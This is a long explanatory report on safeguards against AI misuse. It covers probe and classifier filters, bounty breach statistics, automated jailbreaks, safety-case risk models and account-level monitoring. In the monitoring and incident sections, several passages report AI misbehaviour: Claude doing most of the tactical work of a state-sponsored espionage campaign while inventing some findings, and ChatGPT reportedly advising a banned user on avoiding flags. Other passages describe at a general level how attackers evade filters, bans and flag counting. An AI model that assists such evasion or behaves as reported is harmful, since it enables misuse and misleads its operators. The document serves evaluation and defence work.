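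A probe also has to be rechecked whenever the company updates the guarded model, because the activations change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes on public models to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the models without changing the probes. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes remained almost as good at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, so a company that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in one round of tests and two of nine in another. In one further case it fell by at least half, making the filter more permissive. Choosing a new threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first round.

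*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that thresholds don't carry over well between sets of prompts either. On a new set, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

In a cascade, scores that drift downwards are more dangerous than scores that drift upwards, because harmful exchanges then skip the second check unnoticed. Upward drift mostly wastes money by sending more harmless exchanges to the expensive classifier. Shire and Kim assume that a company would keep its old probe and threshold after an update. Anthropic may not do this, but it would still have to keep testing its probes to know that they worked as intended.

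### Combining the two scores

The final system runs the probe on all traffic. If the probe's score exceeds a low threshold, a classifier made from Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system calculates

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

The system refuses if the combined score, z, is too high. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1. The combined score is 0.65, so the exchange still looks somewhat suspicious. If the classifier were much more confident that the exchange was harmless and scored it −3, the combined score would fall to −0.25. Neither filter can decide an escalated case alone unless it is much more confident than the other. But the probe has more influence because it also determines which exchanges reach the classifier.

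On the 7,000 recorded exchanges, this pairing stopped more attacks than either filter alone. It also did better than a pair of external classifiers, whose mistakes overlapped more. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they then scored it on, which tends to inflate the result, although equal weights did nearly as well. Google got a similar result by combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about a fiftieth of the cost of Flash alone, which offers some independent support.

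This was the system that flagged 0.05% of live Claude traffic in December 2025. The test used traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was a shadow deployment, in which a company records what a filter would do without letting it affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

In the bounty, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one serious breach, but it did not get the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

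### What the four results can be compared on

| System | Model guarded | Serious breaches | Breaches per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
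| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost column is the most reliable part of the table, because costs don't depend on who attacked the system or how hard they tried. It compares the filters with one another, so the final system's 3.5 is not a percentage of the cost of running Claude. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to that cost for traffic to Claude Opus 4. Sonnet 4.5 is cheaper to run, so the same filters would probably add a larger percentage.

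Anthropic's summary describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison starts from 0.38%, which isn't in the table and is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025 with their chemical-weapons filters. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and ran it on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. From that starting point, the drop to 0.05% is about 32%. The summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused.

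The final system refuses more queries than the two systems before it. On a service with 10 million queries a day, the two-stage cascade would refuse about 3,600 and the final system about 5,000. Some of the difference may come from the traffic, since Anthropic measured the systems over different periods and on different models. Anthropic accepted the extra refusals in exchange for a system that cost an eighth as much and had a lower breach rate. Another version of the paper's abstract, on the accepting conference's website, describes the two-stage cascade as "production-grade" and reports its 0.036% refusal rate. A reader who finds both abstracts could easily mistake the two rates for conflicting measurements of one system.

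Breach rates are the hardest to compare because the bounty changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with the marking schemes. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the payment for attacks that answered fewer questions. The sample questions probably made breaches easier for testers to find, while the lower payments may have discouraged them from reporting partial successes. The published results don't show which effect was larger.

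A rate per thousand queries also depends on how testers work. The final system's testers averaged about 114 queries an hour, which suggests that many of them used programs. A program that tries hundreds of slight variations adds far more queries than a person who spends an hour on one new idea, and so makes the filter look stronger. Anthropic counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using their free access for something else. That removes some irrelevant queries, but a slight variation still counts as much as a new idea.

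The final system's advantage is less clear when measured by time to breach. Its one breach took 30 hours, and the researchers point out that every other system's quickest breach took less time. But breaches of the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average. A second breach would also have doubled the final system's breach rate, putting it above those of the exchange classifier and the cascade.

Under the definition of a serious breach, the table would also omit an attack that drew out complete answers to five of the eight questions, or one that reached 45% of the unguarded model's score on all eight. Both abstracts say that no attack obtained eight answers "comparable in detail" to an undefended model's, which by itself doesn't rule out eight answers at half the detail. The paper states that nobody got eight answers at even half the detail from the final system, but it doesn't say this about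 the two-stage cascade.

More seriously, a footnote reports that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The five breaches in the table don't include these jailbreaks, and neither abstract mentions them. The bounty therefore missed jailbreaks that people with more skill or better tools found in the same system. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether those experts also attacked the final version.

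## February to May 2026: what a red-teaming record can and cannot bound

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, reported that an automated search had produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. Until then, the main evidence for Anthropic's filters was that people had spent thousands of hours attacking them and had rarely succeeded. AISI believes its search was the first automated attack to succeed against those filters. The result raised doubts about how well a good record against one group of attackers predicts performance against the next.

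The attack took AISI months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. The accounts involved were exempt from bans, and a ban would probably have stopped an ordinary user early on. The OpenAI test covered only GPT-5's input classifier. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added countermeasures. AISI doesn't specify which version of Anthropic's filters it attacked, so its result can't be compared directly with the results of the bounty on the January 2026 system.

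Anthropic's own researchers later tried the same attack with 25 harmful biology requests on three models that the company protects with classifiers (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the requests got past Anthropic's latest deployed filter. They scored each exchange separately, so the test doesn't show how soon Anthropic would have noticed the attacker's account.

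### How much one breach in 198,000 queries rules out

The January 2026 system has the lowest breach rate that Anthropic has published for its classifiers. Testers found one serious breach in 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. The rates are 0.0051 and 0.0187 serious breaches per thousand queries, but with so few breaches, chance could explain much of the difference.

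The Poisson distribution gives a way to estimate how much. It describes how often rare events occur if every attempt has the same small chance of producing one. If testers should find λ breaches on average, the probability that they find exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!.

A 95% interval contains the values of λ that fit the observed count reasonably well. For a count of one, it runs from 0.025, where finding even one breach would be unlikely, to 5.57, where finding as few as one would be unlikely. Dividing by 198 gives about 0.0001 to 0.028 breaches per thousand queries, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one breach in 7.8 million queries to one in 36,000.

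The 2025 design's interval is 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand, which overlaps most of the final system's range. The two systems Anthropic tested in between have intervals of 0.001 to 0.032 and 0.003 to 0.021.

Two rates can differ even if their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is more informative. The two bounties together produced 14 breaches in 893,000 queries, and 22% of those queries went to the final system. If both systems were equally easy to break, each breach would have had a 22% chance of occurring in the final system. The probability that at most one of the 14 did is

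0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

A result this favourable would therefore occur about one time in seven even if the new system were no better. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

The evidence that the redesigns helped as a group is somewhat stronger. Testers found eight serious breaches in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045. But anyone who chooses a comparison after seeing the results can often find one that looks convincing. The calculation also doesn't account for Anthropic's changes to the questions and rewards between tests.

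### What zero findings mean

Nobody got the final system to answer all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Zero successes still leave some risk, and statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how large it could be. If each of n attempts independently has a chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If p were higher, the chance of seeing no successes would be below 5%.

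For 198,000 queries, the limit is 0.015 per thousand, or one success in 66,000 queries. Testers of the 2025 design found four jailbreaks of this kind in 695,000 queries, about 0.006 per thousand, which is below that limit. At the same rate, testers of the final system would have found 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the final system was better than 0.006 per thousand, testers would have needed about 520,000 queries without a success.

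The breach rate is no less uncertain when measured per hour than per query. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one breach, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 310 hours to one every 69,000 hours.

### Why attackers are not random draws

All these calculations assume that each query is independent and has the same chance of success. This is reasonable for a factory testing light bulbs taken at random from a production line, but less so for attackers, who choose their queries and learn from the results.

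The 198,000 queries contain far fewer separate ideas, because many are probably slight variations on earlier ones. Counting people may be more realistic. In Anthropic's first private bounty, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the share who could find one. Among a thousand attackers with similar skill and patience, as many as 16 might succeed, and any one of them could help the rest by publishing the method.

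A rate per query also averages each success over the failed queries that led to it. AISI reports that its search needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filters and cost about $330. If the search counts as one breach, the rate is 0.0015 per thousand queries, lower than in any of Anthropic's four bounties. Anthropic used this measure to compare its systems, and by it the filters would have looked unusually strong, even though the attacker ended up with a method that also worked on questions it had not practised on.

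The most serious problem is that future attackers may use methods no tester has tried. A bounty gives some information about how often similar people will succeed with similar methods, but it sets no statistical limit on how often a new method will succeed, however many queries the testers send. AISI showed this in practice with its automated search.

A breach during red-teaming proves that a weakness exists, and a long search without a breach shows that the methods people tried are unlikely to work quickly. But the intervals describe only the uncertainty due to chance, so the real uncertainty about a new attacker is wider.

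### Errors outside the interval

A large test can make its result look more certain than it is. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that its filters missed 0.3% of about 10,000 prompts that used known jailbreak techniques. That is roughly 30 misses, with a 95% interval of 0.20% to 0.43%. Another 10,000 prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval further but show nothing about new techniques. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on artificial tests can end up fitting their filters to a limited set of cases.

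Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, so the model recognises them. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had listed this among the weaknesses of current safety tests. Anthropic also criticised single-prompt tests, because a user may reveal a harmful purpose only over several messages.

Graders make mistakes too. They are often language models, which Anthropic acknowledges can overlook dangerous information or favour longer answers, Business Standard reported. They also sometimes leave an answer unmarked, and if the researchers count unmarked answers as safe, they will underestimate how often the filter fails. With so few serious breaches in total, even one mistake matters. If the graders missed one serious breach of the final system, counting it would raise the upper end of the system's interval from 0.028 to 0.036 per thousand.

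The results also depend on who the testers are and how hard they try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies choose contractors for their skill at getting past safeguards and pay them a wage plus a bonus for success. The contractors should own no shares in the company, because shareholders could lose money by delaying a release. The paper also recommends removing contractors who do much worse than the others, because testers can get bored and stop looking for new attacks.

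In its later bounties, Anthropic raised the top reward and added 5% for each additional answer at least three-quarters as detailed as an unguarded model's. Higher pay may attract better testers but doesn't guarantee that they will find what others can. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that bounty participants had missed.

A company can partly compensate by making the testers' job easier. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving testers full knowledge of the defences, or loosening the filters' thresholds, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers do. Failure under these conditions is stronger evidence than failure under ordinary ones, but if the testers succeed, the company has to work out whether the attack would also have beaten the normal settings.

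Finally, the system changes after the test. A repair can make an old breach irrelevant, while a new model or a software fault, like the one in Anthropic's first private bounty, can open another. The same model may also have different safeguards on different platforms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, therefore recommends that companies report results separately for each major version they offer and update them when new weaknesses emerge.

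GovAI says there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards. Davies, who works on AISI's tests, says the public evidence is mixed. Social media posts make models look very easy to break, while company papers can make them look hard to break. Both can be right, because they use different definitions of a breach.

### Do jailbreaks make the answers worse?

Companies have sometimes argued that a breach is less dangerous than it looks because jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Anthropic argued this for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but its evidence came from one jailbreak and a small trial. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested the claim much more thoroughly.

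The researchers collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, expert red-teamers and published research. Nineteen used codes to disguise the text, and the others used methods such as role play or misleading instructions. The researchers gave five Claude models of different ability harmless questions from five multiple-choice biology tests, and compared each model's scores with and without each jailbreak. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for the best way to ask.

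Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when it had the maximum time to reason. With a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

The percentage losses understate the damage to the weaker model because they include the part of its score it could get by guessing. On a test with four options per question, a model that falls from 60% to 40% has lost a third of its score but 57% of its advantage over guessing, while one that falls from 90% to 83% has lost only about 11%. The difference in damage between weak and strong models is therefore probably larger than in the headline figures.

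One reason is that stronger models are better at reading codes. Zhu and colleagues examined answers from three of the models and found that correct decoding correlated closely with correct answers, and that Claude Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Models generally lost more performance with longer jailbreaks and on tests that required more reasoning. Averaged across the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended least. There were only five tests, so other differences between them could explain part of this pattern.

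These results help reconcile earlier findings that seemed to conflict. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two coded attacks had sharply reduced Claude Opus 4's scores, whereas AISI had found jailbreaks that caused almost no loss. The loss depends on both the attack and the model. AISI's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's scores by just 2%, and versions that evaded the classifier more successfully didn't reduce the quality of the answers any further. A company therefore can't assume that getting past its filter will make an attacker's answers worse.

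The study has important limits. All the models were Anthropic's, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't beat its current classifiers. The questions were harmless, so the researchers had to assume that harmful ones would show the same pattern. Practical misuse may also resemble a task with many steps more than a multiple-choice test. In a preliminary test on such a task, selected jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

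Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse when they argue that the model is safe, unless someone has tested the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task. This is sensible even if the 40% figure holds up, because attackers can choose the jailbreak that worsens answers least.

### Turning effort into risk

To judge whether a model is safe enough to release, a company needs an argument about how much harm the remaining weaknesses could cause, which a count of breaches doesn't provide. Engineers in other industries often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. According to AISI, a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two.

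AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse. A company should first state what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, then describe the safeguards it plans to use. Next, it should collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either gathering or checking that evidence, and plan regular retests. Finally, it should decide whether the evidence and the retesting plan are good enough.

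Clymer and colleagues worked through an example of such a case for a hypothetical company. The attackers they consider have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and each works on a harmful project for more than two weeks. The company records how long each red-teamer takes to get useful answers to more and more of the requests such a project would need, rather than counting breaches. Red-teamers keep their accounts even when they would have been banned. For each such ban, the company adds the time it would take to get a new account, which it estimates in a separate test.

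The model then treats the filters as a delay. If r requests would take a novice r/Q weeks with an unguarded model, and getting them past the safeguards takes another E(r) weeks, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q),

where p is the chance that the project succeeds after the time in brackets. This equation assumes that a jailbroken answer is as useful as an unguarded one, so it already follows the advice from Zhu and colleagues. The added risk per year is

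U = a · D · ∫ [p_guarded(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, p_none is the chance of success without the AI model, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and red-teaming shows that an attacker spends two extra weeks getting past the filters for each week of useful help. Thirty-six weeks with the guarded model would then give the attacker as much useful help as 12 weeks with an unguarded one.

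| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 36 weeks | 10% | 1% | 10% | 2% |

Averaged over all attempts, the chance of success is 0.13% without AI, 1.66% with the unguarded model and 0.23% with the guarded one. With 20 attempts a year, the unguarded model adds about 0.31 successes a year, or roughly one every three years. The guarded model adds 0.02, or one every 50 years. If the company had set its limit at 0.03 added successes a year, it could release the guarded model.

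The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that evading the filters keeps taking time. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption, because someone who has found one can use it for every later request. In Anthropic's tests of the exchange classifier, the one attack that answered all eight questions took 100 hours to develop, or about two and a half working weeks. Suppose the attackers in the example had to spend that time once and then had unrestricted access. If their chance of success rises steadily between the points in the table, the guarded model would add about 0.24 successes a year, twelve times the earlier figure and eight times the company's limit. A novice might take much longer than a skilled tester to find such an attack, but could also copy one from the internet.

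How long a breach remains usable therefore matters more than how soon the first one occurs. Clymer and colleagues want companies to keep testing after release, and to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. They checked this deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because people still needed time to complete their projects. Clymer and colleagues don't solve the problem of harm that someone could cause within a few days, for which the deadline would be too slow. This kind of case is also hard to make for projects that need only a few harmful answers.

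AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) presents the model as one possible way to connect test results to release decisions. It improves on a bare breach count because the company has to state its assumptions and others can challenge them. However, Clymer and colleagues call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, including the assumption that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. They argue that a company can allow for false assumptions by choosing pessimistic values, but that too much pessimism would produce false warnings and burden companies for no benefit.

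The weakest inputs are how many people will try and how long they will persist. A company can measure how long its testers take to get past a filter, even if the testers differ from real attackers. It can also run trials to see how much an unguarded model helps novices. But it has no comparable way to observe people who might attempt a biological attack, so the risk model has to use experts' estimates. In the example, if 20% of attempts rather than 10% lasted 36 weeks, and fewer people gave up after four, the added risk would double to 0.04 a year. The company would then exceed its limit with the same filters and test results.

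*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also says that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that researchers need to do more work to relate that difficulty to overall risk. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2025 for not setting a maximum leakage rate for Claude Opus 4. Providers' own records offer some evidence about persistence, since they show how often users return after a block and what they try next.

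## From blocked messages to suspended accounts: monitoring and human review

Most people who misuse a model need more than one answer, and each request leaves a record with the provider. In account-level monitoring, the provider searches those records for signs of misuse across many requests by one user or by linked users. This can interrupt a harmful project, usually by ending the user's access and occasionally by involving the police, but it can't take back harmful output the user has already received.

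### What a single exchange can't show

In one common attack, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A filter checks each variation separately, although anyone who saw them together would recognise the attempt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this example, along with espionage and data extortion, which can consist of many ordinary-looking technical tasks. Theft of a customer's access key can be just as hard to spot. A request that is normal for a security company may be very odd for a hospital, but a filter that checks only the request has no information about which customer's key was used to send it.

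AISI called for monitoring across interactions after its automated search, which sent about 660,000 queries, got past Anthropic's filters. Even if the queries had looked as innocent as ordinary traffic, a filter that flags 0.05% of traffic would have flagged about 330 of them.

To find such patterns, a provider has to store conversations for a while and examine them again. No user is waiting at this stage, so the provider can use classifiers that would be too slow for live traffic. A language model can summarise each conversation and combine the summaries, so that an investigator can see what an account has done over a month without reading every message. Other software can look for accounts that probably belong to one person, such as those that share a payment card or send nearly identical prompts.

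### What happens to a flag at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles possible violence. If a user starts describing an attack on a workplace, for example, an automated system such as a classifier or a reasoning model flags the conversation. A trained reviewer then reads it in context, including the surrounding messages and any relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review, or decide that the user has broken the rules.

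If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account and may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. In a small number of cases that suggest serious harm outside the chat, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to other people.

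Human review can correct false alarms but does much less to catch misses, because reviewers mostly see what software has already flagged. In its account of its work against child sexual exploitation, OpenAI says its experts review material only when a classifier flags possible abuse. The later steps therefore depend on the initial automated check.

### Why counting flags is not enough

The simplest way to choose accounts for review is to count their flags. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary requests, and each flag is independent of the others. A user who makes 2,000 requests a month should expect one false flag. Using the Poisson distribution with λ = 1, the chance of ten or more is

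1 − e^(−1) · (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/9!) ≈ 0.00000011,

or about one in nine million. Ten flags are therefore very unlikely to be bad luck.

A user whose requests are flagged often may still be innocent. If the filter flags 2% of requests from a biologist who studies dangerous viruses, she should expect 40 flags in 2,000 requests. An attacker might hide 50 harmful requests among 2,000. If the filter catches 60% of those, the attacker gets about 30 flags, fewer than the biologist.

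The table applies these invented figures to a service with a million accounts, each making 2,000 requests a month. A thousand of the accounts belong to specialists like the biologist, and 20 belong to attackers.

| Flags needed for a review | Ordinary users reviewed | Specialists reviewed | Attackers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 631,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 3 | about 80,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
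| 5 | about 3,700 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 | probably none | 1,000 | 20 |
| 50 | none | about 70 | probably none |

With a threshold of ten flags, reviewers would examine about 1,020 accounts, of which only 2% would belong to attackers. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because at 50 flags the list still includes some of the biologists but none of the attackers. Reviewers have to read what these people asked for and find out who they are.

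If each review took 20 minutes, two people would need a month to review 1,020 accounts. Reviewing every account with at least three flags in the same time would take about 170 people, and they would read the private conversations of some 80,000 users who had done nothing wrong.

Real flags are not independent, so many more ordinary users would reach ten flags than the calculation suggests. A novelist working on a poisoning scene could collect ten in an evening, and someone who keeps re-sending one refused question may get a flag each time. Attackers can also keep their counts low. If the attacker in the example spread the 50 harmful requests over 20 accounts, each account would get only one or two extra flags, and the provider would learn almost nothing from the counts unless it could link the accounts.

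### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

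The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, as in the piecemeal misuse that Glukhov and colleagues had predicted. The software also did much of the work of combining the jobs into an attack, and Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

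Substantial help got through. Claude wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords, and searched stolen data for anything valuable. It also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic doesn't say which system detected the attack or how much activity it took to trigger it.

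The investigation lasted ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. It disclosed the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. But Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked before anyone noticed.

If a monitor took even a day to raise an alarm, the break-in could already be over. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness. In another, it took two to six hours to copy and sort a database. The human operators spent at most half an hour on the two tasks combined.

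Anthropic responded by improving its cybersecurity classifiers and prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The case is good evidence that monitoring can find misuse that filters miss, although almost everything known about it comes from Anthropic. The case doesn't show how often monitoring succeeds, because a company can describe only the campaigns it discovers. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers dozens of groups, but that number could reflect better detection, more misuse or both.

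### The Tumbler Ridge attack

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI decided that the messages didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It banned the account but didn't tell the police.

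On 10 February 2026, eight months later, the 18-year-old user killed two family members at home and six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, then died by suicide.

In this case, the software flagged the account and people reviewed it, but the ban did not keep the user away from ChatGPT. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for recognising banned users had missed. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, acknowledged this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon.

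Mark Follman, a journalist at the American magazine *Mother Jones*, later reviewed large parts of the user's ChatGPT history, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. The user told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot reportedly explained the reason and advised the user on avoiding another flag. It refused some later requests, but the user got past refusals by repeating or slightly rewording the requests. OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, so it is unclear whether the automated system missed a user it had caught before or the failure came later, in the review or the decision about what to do.

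O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February 2026, lists what OpenAI had changed and what it promised to change. In the preceding months, it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. A case can now qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon and a time. Under these criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. She also promised:

- direct points of contact with Canadian police
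- better detection of banned users who return
- periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger automated flags for violence
- referrals to local support for users in distress

Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments (BetaKit, *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

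Nobody can know whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. The messages might have led them to act again, or might have added little to what they already knew.

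Looser criteria can also do harm. OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause. We can't tell whether its old criteria were too strict from a single case that became known because it ended in a massacre. We would also need to know how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

The second account also matters for other kinds of misuse, because OpenAI had counted on bans to stop anyone from developing a jailbreak like AISI's against GPT-5. If a banned user can open a new account in minutes and the provider doesn't recognise them, even frequent bans will barely slow them down. Identity checks would make returning harder, but providers mainly use them for trusted users who want fewer restrictions.

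### Storing conversations for 30 days

A provider can't search conversations it has deleted. Many business customers had zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required these customers to accept 30 days of storage to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The rule didn't affect people with ordinary consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

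By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation, a member of a small approved group may open it, and a log that reviewers can't alter records the access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Thirty days of records is long enough to reveal a burst of attacks or a fast operation like GTG-1002. It is less useful for catching a novice who works on a biological weapon for months, the kind of case that most worried Anthropic when it released Claude Opus 4. If none of the novice's messages from January were flagged, Anthropic would have no record of them by March.

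Many customers, especially in regulated industries, objected to the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists their reasons. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts. Strict rules may also limit who can see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or information that could move share prices, so a reviewer at an AI company may not be allowed to read them.

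On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed an alternative for these customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The data stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start releasing it more widely in September.

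Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in early September. The Stack presented it as an answer for customers put off by the earlier policy. The two designs differ in who receives an alert.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations can stay | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's under the customer's key | Customer's own cloud storage |
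| What the provider's staff see | Type and severity of the alert | No human review by Anthropic required |
| Who investigates | Customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert | Customer |

Both arrangements protect confidentiality by giving up some of what human review adds. An alert that shows only "biology, high severity" looks the same for the biologist and the attacker in the earlier example, so OpenAI has to rely on the customer to explain it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that under Anthropic's design, the customer also has to find people to handle the alerts. Review by the customer could work well when a thief has stolen a bank's access key, since the bank knows its own staff and wants to stop the thief. It would work badly if the people running the customer's business were misusing the model, because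 they would be investigating themselves.

The transition to Anthropic's system, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, also leaves a gap in monitoring. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Fable 5.2, released that November, says eligible customers can meanwhile use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The live classifiers still check each exchange, but Anthropic can't compare stored exchanges over time, which it had described in June as necessary for detecting some attacks. These customers are established businesses and are probably less likely than an anonymous user to misuse the model, but Anthropic had cited the theft of business customers' credentials as a reason for monitoring them.

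### What the published figures cover

OpenAI publishes several counts that are easy to mistake for measures of its monitoring. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and its separate report for the second half of 2025.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For user data other than content | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
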